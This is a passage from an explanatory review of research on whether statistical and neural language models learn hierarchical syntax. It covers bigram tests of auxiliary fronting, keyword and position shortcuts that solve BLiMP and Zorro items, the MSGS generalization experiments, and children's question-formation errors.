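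Comparing the two sentences means multiplying along each row. The 0.04 for *is crying* cancels the 0.04 for *who crying*, since neither pair occurs and both end in the same word. The 0.03 for *crying hurt* cancels the 0.03 for *is hurt* for the same reason. That leaves 134.84 for *who is* against 7.18 for *crying is*, so the grammatical question is about 19 times as likely. Over the sentence's eight words, the difference in cross-entropy is about half a bit per word.

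If the corpus had not contained *who is*, the sentence with that pair would also have had a value of 7.18, and the two sentences would have tied. The template guarantees a tie whenever none of the six pairs occurs in the corpus, because the second words of the three pairs are *is*, *crying* and *hurt* in both versions, though in a different order, so the word-frequency terms have the same product.

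The template also puts *who is* or *that is* into every grammatical test sentence and into no ungrammatical one. Both pairs are common for such a small corpus. Of the 391 different word pairs that distinguished the sentences in the 100 test items, these two had the second and seventh highest probabilities. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to them. They call such a pair a marker bigram, and expect a bigram model to do well on any test where the grammatical sentences regularly contain one and the ungrammatical ones do not.

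The model chose wrongly when pairs in the ungrammatical sentence, such as *is* with the word after it, were frequent enough to outweigh the marker, so its exact score depended on the wording of the test sentences. A second arbitrary set gave 84% correct. The score rose to 93% when Kam and colleagues chose words to strengthen one of the other pairs in the grammatical sentences, and fell to 83% when they did the same in the ungrammatical sentences. The marker kept the score above 80% in every version.

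### Where *who is* came from

The children in the recordings were between one and two years old, and their mothers seldom used relative clauses. Kam and colleagues searched the corpus by hand and found only 19 relative clauses with a relative pronoun, none of which contained *who is* or *that is*. All 12 cases of *who is* came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 of *that is* came from sentences in which the speaker points something out, such as "That is a rose."

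The model could use *who is* and *that is* as markers only because English happens to spell its relative pronouns like other words, and those other words often stand before *is*. *Statistics vs. UG in Language Acquisition* (2005), a first report of the work, reports that *who* was a relative pronoun 3 times and a question word 44 times, while *that* was a relative pronoun 14 times and something else 778 times. Because *that* has so many other uses, *that is* is a much weaker marker than *who is*. By the same arithmetic as before, it makes the grammatical version only about three times more likely.

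Speakers may also pronounce the *who* of a question differently from the *who* of a relative clause. A child could then hear a difference that the written transcripts do not preserve.

### Six experiments

Kam and colleagues next changed the test in several ways to see whether anything besides the marker supported the right choice. They counted the model as undecided when the two sentences had the same cross-entropy.

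| Experiment | Pairs tested | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replication | 100 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 2. Relative pronouns marked as such | 100 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| 3. Relative pronouns replaced by *the* | 100 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 4. Object-gap relative clauses | 100 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 5. Questions with *do* | 100 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| 6. Dutch | 40 | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

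The second experiment removed the overlap in spelling. Kam and colleagues rewrote every relative pronoun in the corpus and the test sentences as *who-rel* or *that-rel*, which made English resemble Finnish or Hebrew, where relative pronouns do not look like any other word. *Who-rel is* appeared in every grammatical test sentence but never in the corpus, so it gave no advantage. In the third experiment, they replaced every relative pronoun with *the* to imitate German, whose relative pronouns resemble its articles. This restored the overlap, but *the* is almost never followed by *is*, and the score stayed at 18%.

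The 18% score is below chance largely because undecided sentence pairs do not count as correct. If a coin toss settled each tie, the model would score about 41% in both experiments. That is still below half, probably because the ungrammatical versions contain word pairs that mothers do use, such as *is* with a simple adjective.

The size of the drop depended on the test sentences. When Berwick and colleagues repeated the second experiment with Reali and Christiansen's own items, the score fell from 96% to 69%, with 16% wrong and 15% undecided. They attribute the smaller drop to simpler sentences, many of which ended in a single adjective, whereas Kam and colleagues had used endings such as *for Paul's birthday*. Some cues besides the marker therefore helped on Reali and Christiansen's items, but not on more varied sentences of the same type.

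In their fourth experiment, Kam and colleagues used unmodified English but changed the type of relative clause. In "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" the wagon is the object of *pushing*, so the relative clause begins with its own subject, *your sister*, and the pairs *who is* and *that is* cannot occur. The ungrammatical version is "\*Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?" None of the six word pairs that distinguish these two sentences occurs in the corpus, and the model gives both sentences the same probability. Of the 100 items, the model tied on 50, chose correctly on 35 and chose incorrectly on 15. The corpus therefore slightly favors the grammatical question but provides no clear marker of it.

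The fifth experiment used sentences whose main verb needs *do* to form a question, such as "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" and "\*Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?" The two questions contain different words, so the word-frequency terms no longer cancel. In the corpus, *play* is nearly fifty times as common as *plays*, which favors the ungrammatical version, and *want* is about twelve times as common as *wants*, which favors the grammatical one. The pair *want a* also occurs in the corpus, which helps the grammatical version a little. When all the terms are multiplied, the ungrammatical question is about three times more likely, almost entirely because mothers say *play* so often. The model was right on about half of the 100 pairs.

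Dutch forms questions by moving the verb to the front, whether or not it is an auxiliary. "Wil de baby die op de nieuwe stoel zit een koekje?" (Does the baby that is sitting on the new chair want a cookie?) begins with *wil*, the verb of the main clause, and its ungrammatical partner begins with *zit*, the verb of the relative clause. Kam and colleagues trained the model on 21,557 utterances addressed to Dutch children. It got this pair right, but preferred "\*Lijkt de kok die moe maakt een cake?" to the correct "Maakt de kok die moe lijkt een cake?" (Is the cook who looks tired making a cake?). The model did poorly because the counts did not favor the grammatical version, not because data were missing. More of the distinguishing word pairs occurred in the Dutch corpus than in the English one for the questions with *do*. With only 40 test items, though, the Dutch percentage is less precise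 than the English ones.

In the 2005 report, the bigram model also assigns a higher probability to "\*Scared you want to the doggie" than to "She can hear what we're saying". This comparison has little bearing on the dispute, because the two sentences express different messages.

### What Kam and colleagues conclude

Kam and colleagues write that their data leave open whether the speech children hear is rich enough to learn syntax from, and they do not claim to have vindicated Chomsky. Reali and Christiansen had shown that this speech contains a usable clue to one type of question, but it may not contain clues to every other type. A stronger learner might still succeed on the types where the bigram model failed.

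Kam and colleagues object to calling the 96% a grasp of question formation. Someone who knows the hierarchical rule can apply it with any auxiliary and any kind of relative clause in the subject. They would also have accepted a lesser achievement, a different marker for each type of question, but they found none in the last three experiments. They suggest that word-pair statistics might still help a child get started. A child who relied on them permanently, without forming a rule, would make glaring mistakes wherever the statistics favor the wrong form. They also suggest, explicitly as speculation, that moving from statistics to rules might require inborn guidance.

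They also propose that researchers who report that a model has learned something from indirect evidence should identify that evidence. This takes a few multiplications with a bigram model but is much harder with a neural network, which is one reason why builders of later benchmarks have also tested models based on short word sequences on their items.

Kam and colleagues discuss a possible defense of the bigram model, that the overlap in spelling may help children rather than being a flaw in the test. A child who did not distinguish the *who* of questions from the *who* of relative clauses would get these questions right before hearing a relative clause. But such a child should also make mistakes, such as accepting "\*Hug the boy this is crying", with *this* as a relative pronoun. Kam and colleagues know of no evidence that children make such mistakes, or that languages without the overlap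 are harder to learn.

### More data, longer sequences and structure

The corpus was small, and a child hears far more than ten thousand sentences. Kam (2009), in *Contributions of Statistical Induction to Models of Syntax Acquisition*, trained the bigram model on three larger collections: 25,732 utterances addressed to one older child, 110,629 utterances addressed to many children, and about 2.2 million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

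| Training corpus | Original type (*who/that is*) | Object-gap clauses | Questions with *do* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 35 | 49 |
| One older child | 82 | 47 | 55 |
| Many children | 79 | 63 | 70 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 65 | 77 | 71 |

More data improved the model's scores on the harder questions, so its earlier failure was partly due to the small corpus. But its score on the original type of question fell with each larger corpus, presumably because more text also contains more of the word pairs that favor the ungrammatical version. No corpus gave good results on all three types, and newspaper text is a poor substitute for what a small child hears.

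Trigrams added little on the original test. The trigram model gives half the weight to the three-word sequence and divides the rest equally between the word pair and the single word. When Berwick and colleagues reran the test with Reali and Christiansen's sentences, only one of the 100 sentence pairs contained a three-word sequence that occurred in the corpus. For the rest, the model used only word pairs and single words. It scored 95%, and 74% once the relative pronouns had their own labels. The one sequence that occurred, *is open* at the end of a sentence, led the model to choose the ungrammatical "\*Is the box that there is open?"

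Kam also gave the bigram model information about structure. It performed very poorly when she put brackets around the noun phrases, but it finally succeeded on all three types of English question when she replaced each whole noun phrase with the single symbol NP. "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" then becomes "Is NP hurt?", so the relative clause no longer causes difficulty. Grouping words into the phrases that the hierarchical rule depends on was the hard part of the problem, and the NP symbol does this for the model. Kam suggests that a model of this kind might learn the general pattern if it could first assign words to phrases itself.

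### Reali and Christiansen's network

Reali and Christiansen also trained ten simple recurrent networks on the same speech, after replacing each word with one of 14 word classes, such as noun, verb or adjective. They gave the networks the classes of the words in "Is the boy who" and compared the networks' predictions for the next class. The average activation was 0.23 for a verb, as in *who is hungry*, and 0.03 for an adjective, as in *\*who hungry is*. They took this as evidence that a simple learning device can exploit the statistical clues in the corpus.

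Berwick and colleagues rebuilt the networks and found a similar preference for a verb over an adjective, 0.184 against 0.055. When they removed the beginning of the question and gave the networks only the class of *who* (pronoun), the result hardly changed, at 0.173 against 0.055. In the corpus, a verb follows a pronoun 2,504 times and an adjective follows one 250 times, so the counts of neighboring classes are enough to explain the preference at this point. The networks' expectations for other classes also mostly rose and fell with those counts.

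The coding weakened the test further because it put *who*, *she* and *her* into one class, and auxiliaries and main verbs into another. Such input could not be used to try Kam and colleagues' change to the relative pronouns, or a question with two different auxiliaries. The test therefore gave the networks no opportunity to show knowledge beyond word pairs, though they may have had it.

### A learner that has to build the question

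Fitz took up the challenge with a statistical learner, using more varied questions and a harder task. The learner receives the words of a question in no particular order and must put them in order, one word at a time. At each step, it adds together two scores for each remaining word. Adjacency measures how often the word comes directly after the previous one when both occur in a sentence. Prominence measures how often it comes before the other remaining words, at any distance.

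He trained the learner on 20,000 sentences of an artificial English that contained simple questions and statements with relative clauses, but no questions with relative clauses. He then tested it on 40 such questions. It got all of the simplest type right, such as "Were the boys that were dirty playing?" It also got 94% right when the relative clause had an object, as in "Was a brother that was pushing them hungry?", and 71% of object-gap questions such as "Is a cat that a boy is chasing jumping?" The average was 91.25%, and it never made the mistake that the linear rule would produce. Bigram and trigram models did about as well on the simplest questions, but neither built any object-gap questions correctly.

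This answers part of Kam and colleagues' criticism, because no single marker could explain the learner's success on all three types. Fitz calls the result a proof of concept, since an artificial language lacks the noise and variety of real speech. He also found that the learner often made the error predicted by the linear rule when he numbered repeated words in order of occurrence, so that the first *is* in a sentence became a different word from the second. Only 13.75% of its questions were then correct, and about two thirds of the others had that error. Fitz argues that children do not hear numbered auxiliaries and so have no reason to make it.

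In the test that the learner passed, the two auxiliaries in each question were always the same word, and the learner was not given the statement that the question came from. It therefore could not move the wrong auxiliary to the front. Fitz also accepted any grammatical ordering of the words that had the same kind of clauses. If the target was "Is the dog that is running happy?", then "Is the dog that is happy running?" also counted as correct, although the two questions have different meanings.

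## Position and keyword rules that solve grammaticality benchmarks

Kam and colleagues could explain the bigram model's success because all its test sentences came from one template. Current judgment benchmarks use dozens of templates for different parts of English grammar, so no single cue can decide the whole score. But each template can have its own cue, and the benchmark score averages over all the templates.

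### BLiMP and Zorro

BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the most common of these benchmarks. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformer models. Of the 42 that used a benchmark, 29 used BLiMP. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and each set tests one contrast. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items marked for their grammatical properties. The sets fall into 12 categories, four of which appear here.

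| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | \*Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | \*No boy knew at most six guys. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | \*Which is John fixing bikes? |

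Twenty crowd workers each chose the better sentence in five pairs from every set. Individual workers agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 96.4%. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

The four models tested on the benchmark were a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it; an LSTM, a recurrent network with improved memory; and two transformers, Transformer-XL and GPT-2.

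| Model | Size of training text | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 3.1 billion words | 61.2% |
| LSTM | 83 million words | 69.8% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million words | 69.6% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion words | 81.5% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% |

The 5-gram model was trained on 37 times as much text as the LSTM but did worse on BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that statistics about neighboring words are probably not enough to solve the benchmark. That holds for BLiMP as a whole, but not for every one of its 67 sets.

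Zorro is a simpler benchmark based on BLiMP. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *BabyBERTa* to test the model of that name, a small masked model trained on about five million words of speech to children. Many words in BLiMP are too rare for such a model, so Zorro uses only words from BabyBERTa's vocabulary. It has 23 sets of 2,000 sentence pairs. Most of them copy BLiMP sets, but Huebner and colleagues left out those on which earlier models had scored poorly, so they expected Zorro to be easier. To keep the model from using meaning as a clue, they ignored whether sentences made sense, and Zorro includes sentences such as "the lie on the foot is flat".

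BabyBERTa chose correctly in 80.5% of Zorro's pairs, against 81.0% for RoBERTa-base, a masked model trained on about 30 billion words. The near tie depended on the scoring method. When Huebner and colleagues hid each word in turn, as researchers usually do with masked models, RoBERTa-base scored 90.2% and BabyBERTa 78.0%. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because Zorro has changed since the paper. According to the project's page, *Zorro*, the current version capitalizes names and combines the words differently.

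### Rules that need no sentence structure

In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb, as in *casseroles disgust*, so a bigram model could solve them. The other two sets put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake" and "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", each paired with a version that has *bakes*.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that the subject is the leftmost noun in all six sets. The rule "agree with the leftmost noun" therefore solves all six without referring to phrases. It would fail on "The sisters' doctor bakes", where the leftmost noun is plural but the subject, "doctor", is singular.

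Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tried a version of this rule on Zorro that does not need to recognize nouns. One of Zorro's pairs is "the brother by the lion is red ." and "\*the brothers by the lion is red ." Their rule accepts a sentence if its second word ends in *s* and its third-last word is *are*, *were* or *do*, or if neither is true. The full stop counts as a word, so the third-last word in both sentences is *is*, and the rule accepts only the sentence with *brother*. The rule got 98.4% of pairs like this right, and 96.2% of those with a relative clause, such as "the pages that i like were dirty ." Its mistakes came from *feet* and *children*, which are plural but do not end in *s*.

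Another Zorro set tests adjunct islands. English speakers can ask about the object of a main verb, but not about an object inside an added clause that begins with a word like *while*. "what did robert eat while facing the kiss ?" is therefore grammatical, if bizarre, but "\*what did robert eat the kiss while facing ?" is not, because *what* would have to be the object of *facing*. Applying this rule requires knowing which words belong to the *while* clause. But the third-last word, again counting the punctuation mark, is *the* in the good sentence and *while* in the bad one, and choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the* solves all 2,000 pairs.

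The table shows four more rules that solve a whole set without an error, alongside BabyBERTa's accuracy on the same set.

| Set | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Rule | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, reflexives | sarah thinks about herself making a tree . | \*sarah thinks about herself makes a tree . | Fourth-last word ends in *ing* | 89.4% |
| Zorro, quantifiers | no bird could catch more than six plants . | \*The same sentence with *at least* in place of *more than* | Contains *more* or *fewer* | 64.6% |
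| BLiMP, quantifiers | An actor arrived at at most six lakes. | \*No actor arrived at at most six lakes. | First word is not *no* | 61.2% |
| BLiMP, use of *ever* | Even these trucks have often slowed. | \*Even these trucks have ever slowed. | Does not contain *ever* | 27.0% |

### N-gram models and hand-written rules on both benchmarks

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule of this kind for each set in both benchmarks. They also trained two 5-gram models on the child-directed speech used to train BabyBERTa. One counted sequences of words, and the other sequences of parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

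| Method | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | 60.72% |
| 5-gram, words | 63.44% | 50.72% |
| 5-gram, parts of speech | 57.59% | 37.93% |
| At least one 5-gram model correct | 83.43% | 68.32% |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97% | 84.35% |

At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and 23 of the 67 BLiMP sets. These counts come from the paper's tables. The text instead gives 21 BLiMP sets, and it attributes BabyBERTa's Zorro score of 78.91% to the word model. In the appendix, the 23 separate results for the Zorro rules average 95.0% rather than the reported 93.97%.

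The second error in the text affects the argument. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compare the 78.91% with the roughly 60% that Warstadt and colleagues' 5-gram model scored on BLiMP. They take the large gap as a sign that Zorro is a much weaker test, not just one with easier words. With the correct figure of 63.44%, the gap nearly disappears. Zorro still looks weaker, because the hand-written rules solve more of it and Huebner and colleagues started from the easier BLiMP sets.

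The high score for "at least one 5-gram model correct" is also less impressive than it looks, though Vázquez Martínez and colleagues read it as evidence that the sets can be solved from surface properties. Two random guesses would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time. If the two models' errors on Zorro were unrelated, at least one would be right on about 1 − 0.366 × 0.424 = 84.5% of pairs, close to the 83.43% in the table.

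The hand-written rules show that the shortcuts exist, but people who knew the right answers wrote a separate rule for each set. A language model learns from ordinary text, which does not contain those answers. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that it is hard to show that language models do not contain these rules.

### How much a shortcut can add to a score

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a share q of the pairs and the model guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so

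accuracy = q + (1 − q)/2

If shortcuts solve a fraction q = 0.7 of the sentence pairs and a model guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 0.7 + 0.15, or 85%, without any knowledge of structure. On BLiMP, a model would get this score if it had shortcuts for 47 of the 67 sets and guessed on the other 20. That is higher than GPT-2's 81.5% and less than four points below the average person's score.

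A shortcut can also give the wrong answer. If it misleads the model on a share r of the pairs, the model guesses only on what remains, and the accuracy becomes

accuracy = q + (1 − q − r)/2 = (1 + q − r)/2

If a shortcut helps on 70% of pairs and misleads on 10%, the score falls to 80%. An average score therefore shows only the difference between these two shares. The large 5-gram model's 61.2% implies a difference of about 22 percentage points. Neighboring words could help on 22% of pairs and never mislead, or help on 50% and mislead on 28%. Scores on individual sets can distinguish these cases, because the model will score below 50% on a set where a shortcut misleads it.

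The formula gives an upper limit on what a score proves, but it doesn't show that any actual model reached 85% this way. The 5-gram model, which relies on neighboring words, scored far below 85%. To reach that score without syntactic knowledge, a model would need shortcuts that reach further than four words back.

### Whether language models use the shortcuts

Even if a shortcut can solve a benchmark, models may not use it, and some evidence suggests that they do not. BabyBERTa scored only 56.2% on the adjunct islands, where the rule about the third-last word is always right, and 27.0% on the set that can be solved by avoiding *ever*, so it evidently followed neither rule. Shortcuts that a model could learn by predicting words, such as matching a verb to the nearest noun, are more plausible.

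Sentences with a distracting noun test whether a model simply matches the verb to the nearest noun. To score "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", a 5-gram model needs the probability of *bake* after *sisters who met Cheryl*. It has almost certainly never seen that sequence, so it has to rely on shorter ones, and after *Cheryl* alone, *bakes* is more likely than *bake*. The 5-gram model that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues trained fell far below chance on both sets with distracting nouns. Their three neural models stayed above chance, so they were not simply using that shortcut.

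Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues found that a distracting noun lowered GPT-2's score by 22 points, the LSTM's by 20 and Transformer-XL's by 5. A model that always chose agreement with the leftmost noun would not be affected by the distractor, and one that always chose agreement with the nearest noun would get every pair that contained one wrong. GPT-2 and the LSTM did neither, which suggests that they usually used the right noun but were still influenced by the nearer one. An adjective between a determiner and its noun, as in "Ron saw that nice man", lowered the neural models' scores by 3 to 5 points and the 5-gram model's by 35.

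The result does not hold for every neural model. BabyBERTa scored 29.0% and 35.6% on BLiMP's two sets with distracting nouns, close to the 26.2% and 28.3% of a word 5-gram model trained on the same speech, but 72.9% and 64.9% on Zorro's two counterparts. Part of the reason may be how the pairs are built. BLiMP keeps the subject and changes the verb, so a word pair like *Cheryl bakes* appears only in the wrong sentence and favors it. Zorro keeps the verb and changes the subject, so *lion is* appears in both sentences and favors neither. A model that relies only on neighboring words therefore falls below chance on BLiMP but scores about at chance on Zorro, where the 5-gram model got 50.0% and 51.0%.

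The clearest sign of a shortcut comes from sets that require opposite choices. Some BLiMP sets require *that* because the following clause is complete, and others require *who* or *what* because the following clause is missing something.

| | Complete clause | Clause with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad. | Nina has learned who most men sound like. |
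| Unacceptable | \*Danielle finds out who many organizations have alarmed Chad. | \*Nina has learned that most men sound like. |
| 5-gram (3.1 billion words) | 83% | 18% |
| BabyBERTa | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 56% |
| People | 97% | 77% |

A model that always prefers *that* gets every pair in the first column right and every pair in the second column wrong. The 5-gram model and BabyBERTa come close to this. GPT-2 does better but is barely above chance when there is a gap. Anyone who looked only at its 97% would conclude that it had learned when to use *who*. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues use these sets to warn against drawing conclusions about a grammatical rule from a single kind of pair.

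### What a model prefers when both rules fit

The benchmark scores are indirect evidence, since they do not show which rule a model would use if a surface rule and a grammatical rule worked equally well. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with a withheld-case design. Their Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) contains 20 classification tasks, which pair each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features: whether the sentence begins with *the*, whether it contains *the*, whether *the* comes before *a*, how long it is, and whether it is in title case.

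In one task, a model learns to label sentences as 1 or 0 from examples like these:

- "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has the label 1.
- "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" has the label 0.

The main verb in the first sentence ends in *-ing*, and the sentence contains *the*. The second sentence has its *-ing* verb in a subordinate clause and does not contain *the*. The model could therefore learn either the grammatical rule or the keyword rule. The test sentences separate the two rules, as in "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", where the main verb ends in *-ing* but there is no *the*.

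Warstadt and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. They trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested RoBERTa-base. They first checked that each model could learn each feature separately from unambiguous examples. Most could, but the models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two grammatical features, so Warstadt and colleagues excluded the affected results.

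When both rules fitted the examples, the 12 smaller models mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words, favored the grammatical rule with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface rule. In tasks like the one above, it usually relied on grammar even though the presence of *the* predicted the label perfectly. So models acquired the grammatical features long before they relied on them over surface features.

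Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule.

| Words of training text | Share of clarifying examples needed to favor the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if it happens at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
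| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already changing over at 0% |

The preference also depended on the surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they relied heavily on title case and, to a lesser extent, on particular words and their order.

MSGS measures what a model learns from labeled examples, whereas BLiMP compares the probabilities of sentences, so a preference for surface rules on MSGS does not prove that a model uses them on BLiMP. It does make the shortcut explanation more plausible for small models, which researchers use to simulate children. BabyLM is a competition to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, the large majority of entries to the first competition followed the surface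 rules on MSGS. The winner in the 100-million-word category had a weak preference for the grammatical rules.

### Current scores

Large models now do about as well as people on much of BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues collected 368 category scores from papers that appeared up to July 2025, and all but eight were above the baseline. The best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Across models, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for reflexives, verb arguments, quantifiers, island effects, words like *ever*, and verbs and adjectives such as *seem* and *eager*, which take another verb after them.

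The models ranked in much the same order across categories. This suggests that a general ability, rather than a collection of unrelated tricks, determines most of the score. But that ability need not be syntactic, since a model that predicts text better might also learn more shortcuts.

Among models trained on at most 100 million words, the best in Bazin and colleagues' comparison is GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scores 81% on BLiMP after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while GPT-2 scores 75% after 100 million. Bazin and colleagues count a score near 90% as human-level because individual people scored 88.6%, but they add that the 96% scored by people's majority vote might be a fairer standard, since each person judged only 335 pairs. On PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions from the debate over inborn grammar, GPT-2 scored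 only 65% after 10 million words.

To score 86% on BLiMP with only shortcuts and guessing, a model would need shortcuts that help on at least 72% of the pairs. No known learner without syntactic knowledge has shortcuts that help that often. But a model could also reach 86% by knowing some of the rules and using surface cues for the rest.

### Benchmarks without templates

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend sentences that linguists wrote by hand, specifically those in LI-Adger, the collection of journal and textbook examples that Sprouse and colleagues had used in the dispute over gradient acceptability. It has 519 sentence types, with eight sentences of each type and human ratings for all of them. A typical pair is "John tried to win" and "\*John tried himself to win". The sentences make sense, and they cover many more constructions than BLiMP's 67 sets.

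Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested several neural models and a trigram model on them. All the models were further from human performance than on BLiMP. The trigram model, scored with SLOR, did as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues use this result to argue against the view that a model's success tells researchers more than its failure. By that reasoning, they say, the trigram model would be as good a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa.

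The comparison is somewhat uneven because the trigram model learned from 100 million words and BabyBERTa from about five million, and only the trigram model's scores were corrected for word frequency and length. Still, the result shows that BabyBERTa has no clear advantage over a simple model on these sentences, and that a simple model can score well on hand-written sentences.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also measured how much the judgments varied among the eight sentences of each type. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. They conclude that the models do not judge as people do. But the eight sentences contain different words and express different messages, so their probabilities would vary even if a model knew the grammar perfectly. The trigram model scored by plain log probability came closest to people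 on this measure, at 0.331, but that is weak evidence that it has human-like grammar.

The labels are not perfect either. In one pair, "Sarah accurately counted the change" is labeled unacceptable and "Sarah counted the change accurately" is labeled acceptable, but people rated them almost equally (1.21 and 1.23 on a standardized scale). A model that prefers the first sentence is marked wrong even though speakers find the two about equally acceptable.

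MultiBLiMP, which Jaap Jumelet and colleagues released in 2025, avoids templates by taking sentences from grammatically annotated texts in 101 languages and changing the form of a word so that it no longer agrees with another. Rules about the third-last word are of little use on such varied sentences. But when the subject is next to its verb, a model can still choose correctly from how often neighboring words occur together, as in four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement. MultiBLiMP also tests only agreement, so it does not show whether models have learned the rules for questions, gaps and islands.

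## Training networks to turn statements into questions

Questions are central to the debate about what children can learn, and researchers have mostly used the transformation test to study them. They took the method from work with children, and they still compare networks' mistakes with those that children make.

### Children's mistakes

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, wanted children to produce questions they might never have attempted before. They showed each child pictures and asked the child to question a character called Jabba about them. One picture showed a dog asleep on a blue bench and another dog standing up, so the child needed a relative clause to single out one of them. The matching statement was "The dog that is sleeping is on the blue bench". A child who followed the linear rule would ask "\*Is the dog that sleeping is on the blue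 bench?"

Children of this age often overextend rules, as in "Who deaded my kitty cat?", so one might expect some of them to try the linear rule. Crain and Nakayama point out that a child who did so would have trouble giving it up. Adults seldom correct children's grammar, and children mostly ignore corrections. Hearing a correct question with a relative clause in its subject might only lead the child to add the hierarchical rule and keep using both.

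| Group | Questions | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children | 81 | 31 (38%) | 50 (62%) |
| Older children | 87 | 70 (80%) | 17 (20%) |
| All | 168 | 101 (60%) | 67 (40%) |

The children had made only two errors in a warm-up with simpler sentences, so the relative clauses made the task hard. Yet Crain and Nakayama found no questions of the kind that the linear rule produces. A common mistake was to put an auxiliary at the front while leaving both original auxiliaries in place, as in "\*Is the boy who is smoking is crazy?" This error is consistent with the hierarchical rule's choice of auxiliary but does not confirm it, because both original auxiliaries are *is* and nobody can tell which one the child copied.

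The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested another rule that would fit the results. Relative clauses usually contain information the listener already has, so a child could succeed by never moving a word out of a clause whose content is presupposed. Crain and Nakayama conceded that their data did not rule this out. They proposed testing sentences like "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", which does not presuppose any particular boys, and guessed that children would form the question correctly.

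Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, prompted children for such questions in two studies. The children occasionally made errors that break structure dependence. The pattern of doubled auxiliaries also suggested that they were sensitive to which words tend to occur together in the speech they hear. Ambridge and colleagues concluded that the data did not support an innate constraint, and that children might learn structure-dependent grammar from hearing structure-dependent speech. A few errors don't refute the constraint, since people make slips when they speak, but they weaken the argument for it, which relied on children never making such errors.

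### The network version

In *Transformational Networks* (2007), Robert Frank and Donald Mathis trained recurrent networks to produce a question from a statement, whereas Lewis and Elman's network had only predicted the next word of a question. According to McCoy and colleagues, Frank and Mathis's results were hard to interpret because they depended heavily on which auxiliaries the statement contained, which neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear rule predicts.

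In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues expanded the experiment. They trained each network both to copy statements and to turn them into questions, and they ended each statement with a marker indicating which to do. The table shows the combinations the networks saw in training.

| Statement | Copy | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause: *the newt can confuse my yak by the zebra* | Included | Included |
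| Relative clause on the object: *the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep* | Included | Included |
| Relative clause on the subject: *the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak* | Included | Withheld |

Only the withheld combination distinguishes the two rules. The training set had 120,000 sentences from an artificial grammar with 66 words. Going by the frequencies McCoy and colleagues list, about a quarter of these sentences were statements with a relative clause on the subject, which the networks only had to copy.

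McCoy and colleagues used two versions of the language. One used the auxiliaries *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which go with any subject. The other used *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, which have to agree with the subject. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", *do* agrees with *walruses* even though *newt* is closer. They expected this additional evidence of sentence structure to make the networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

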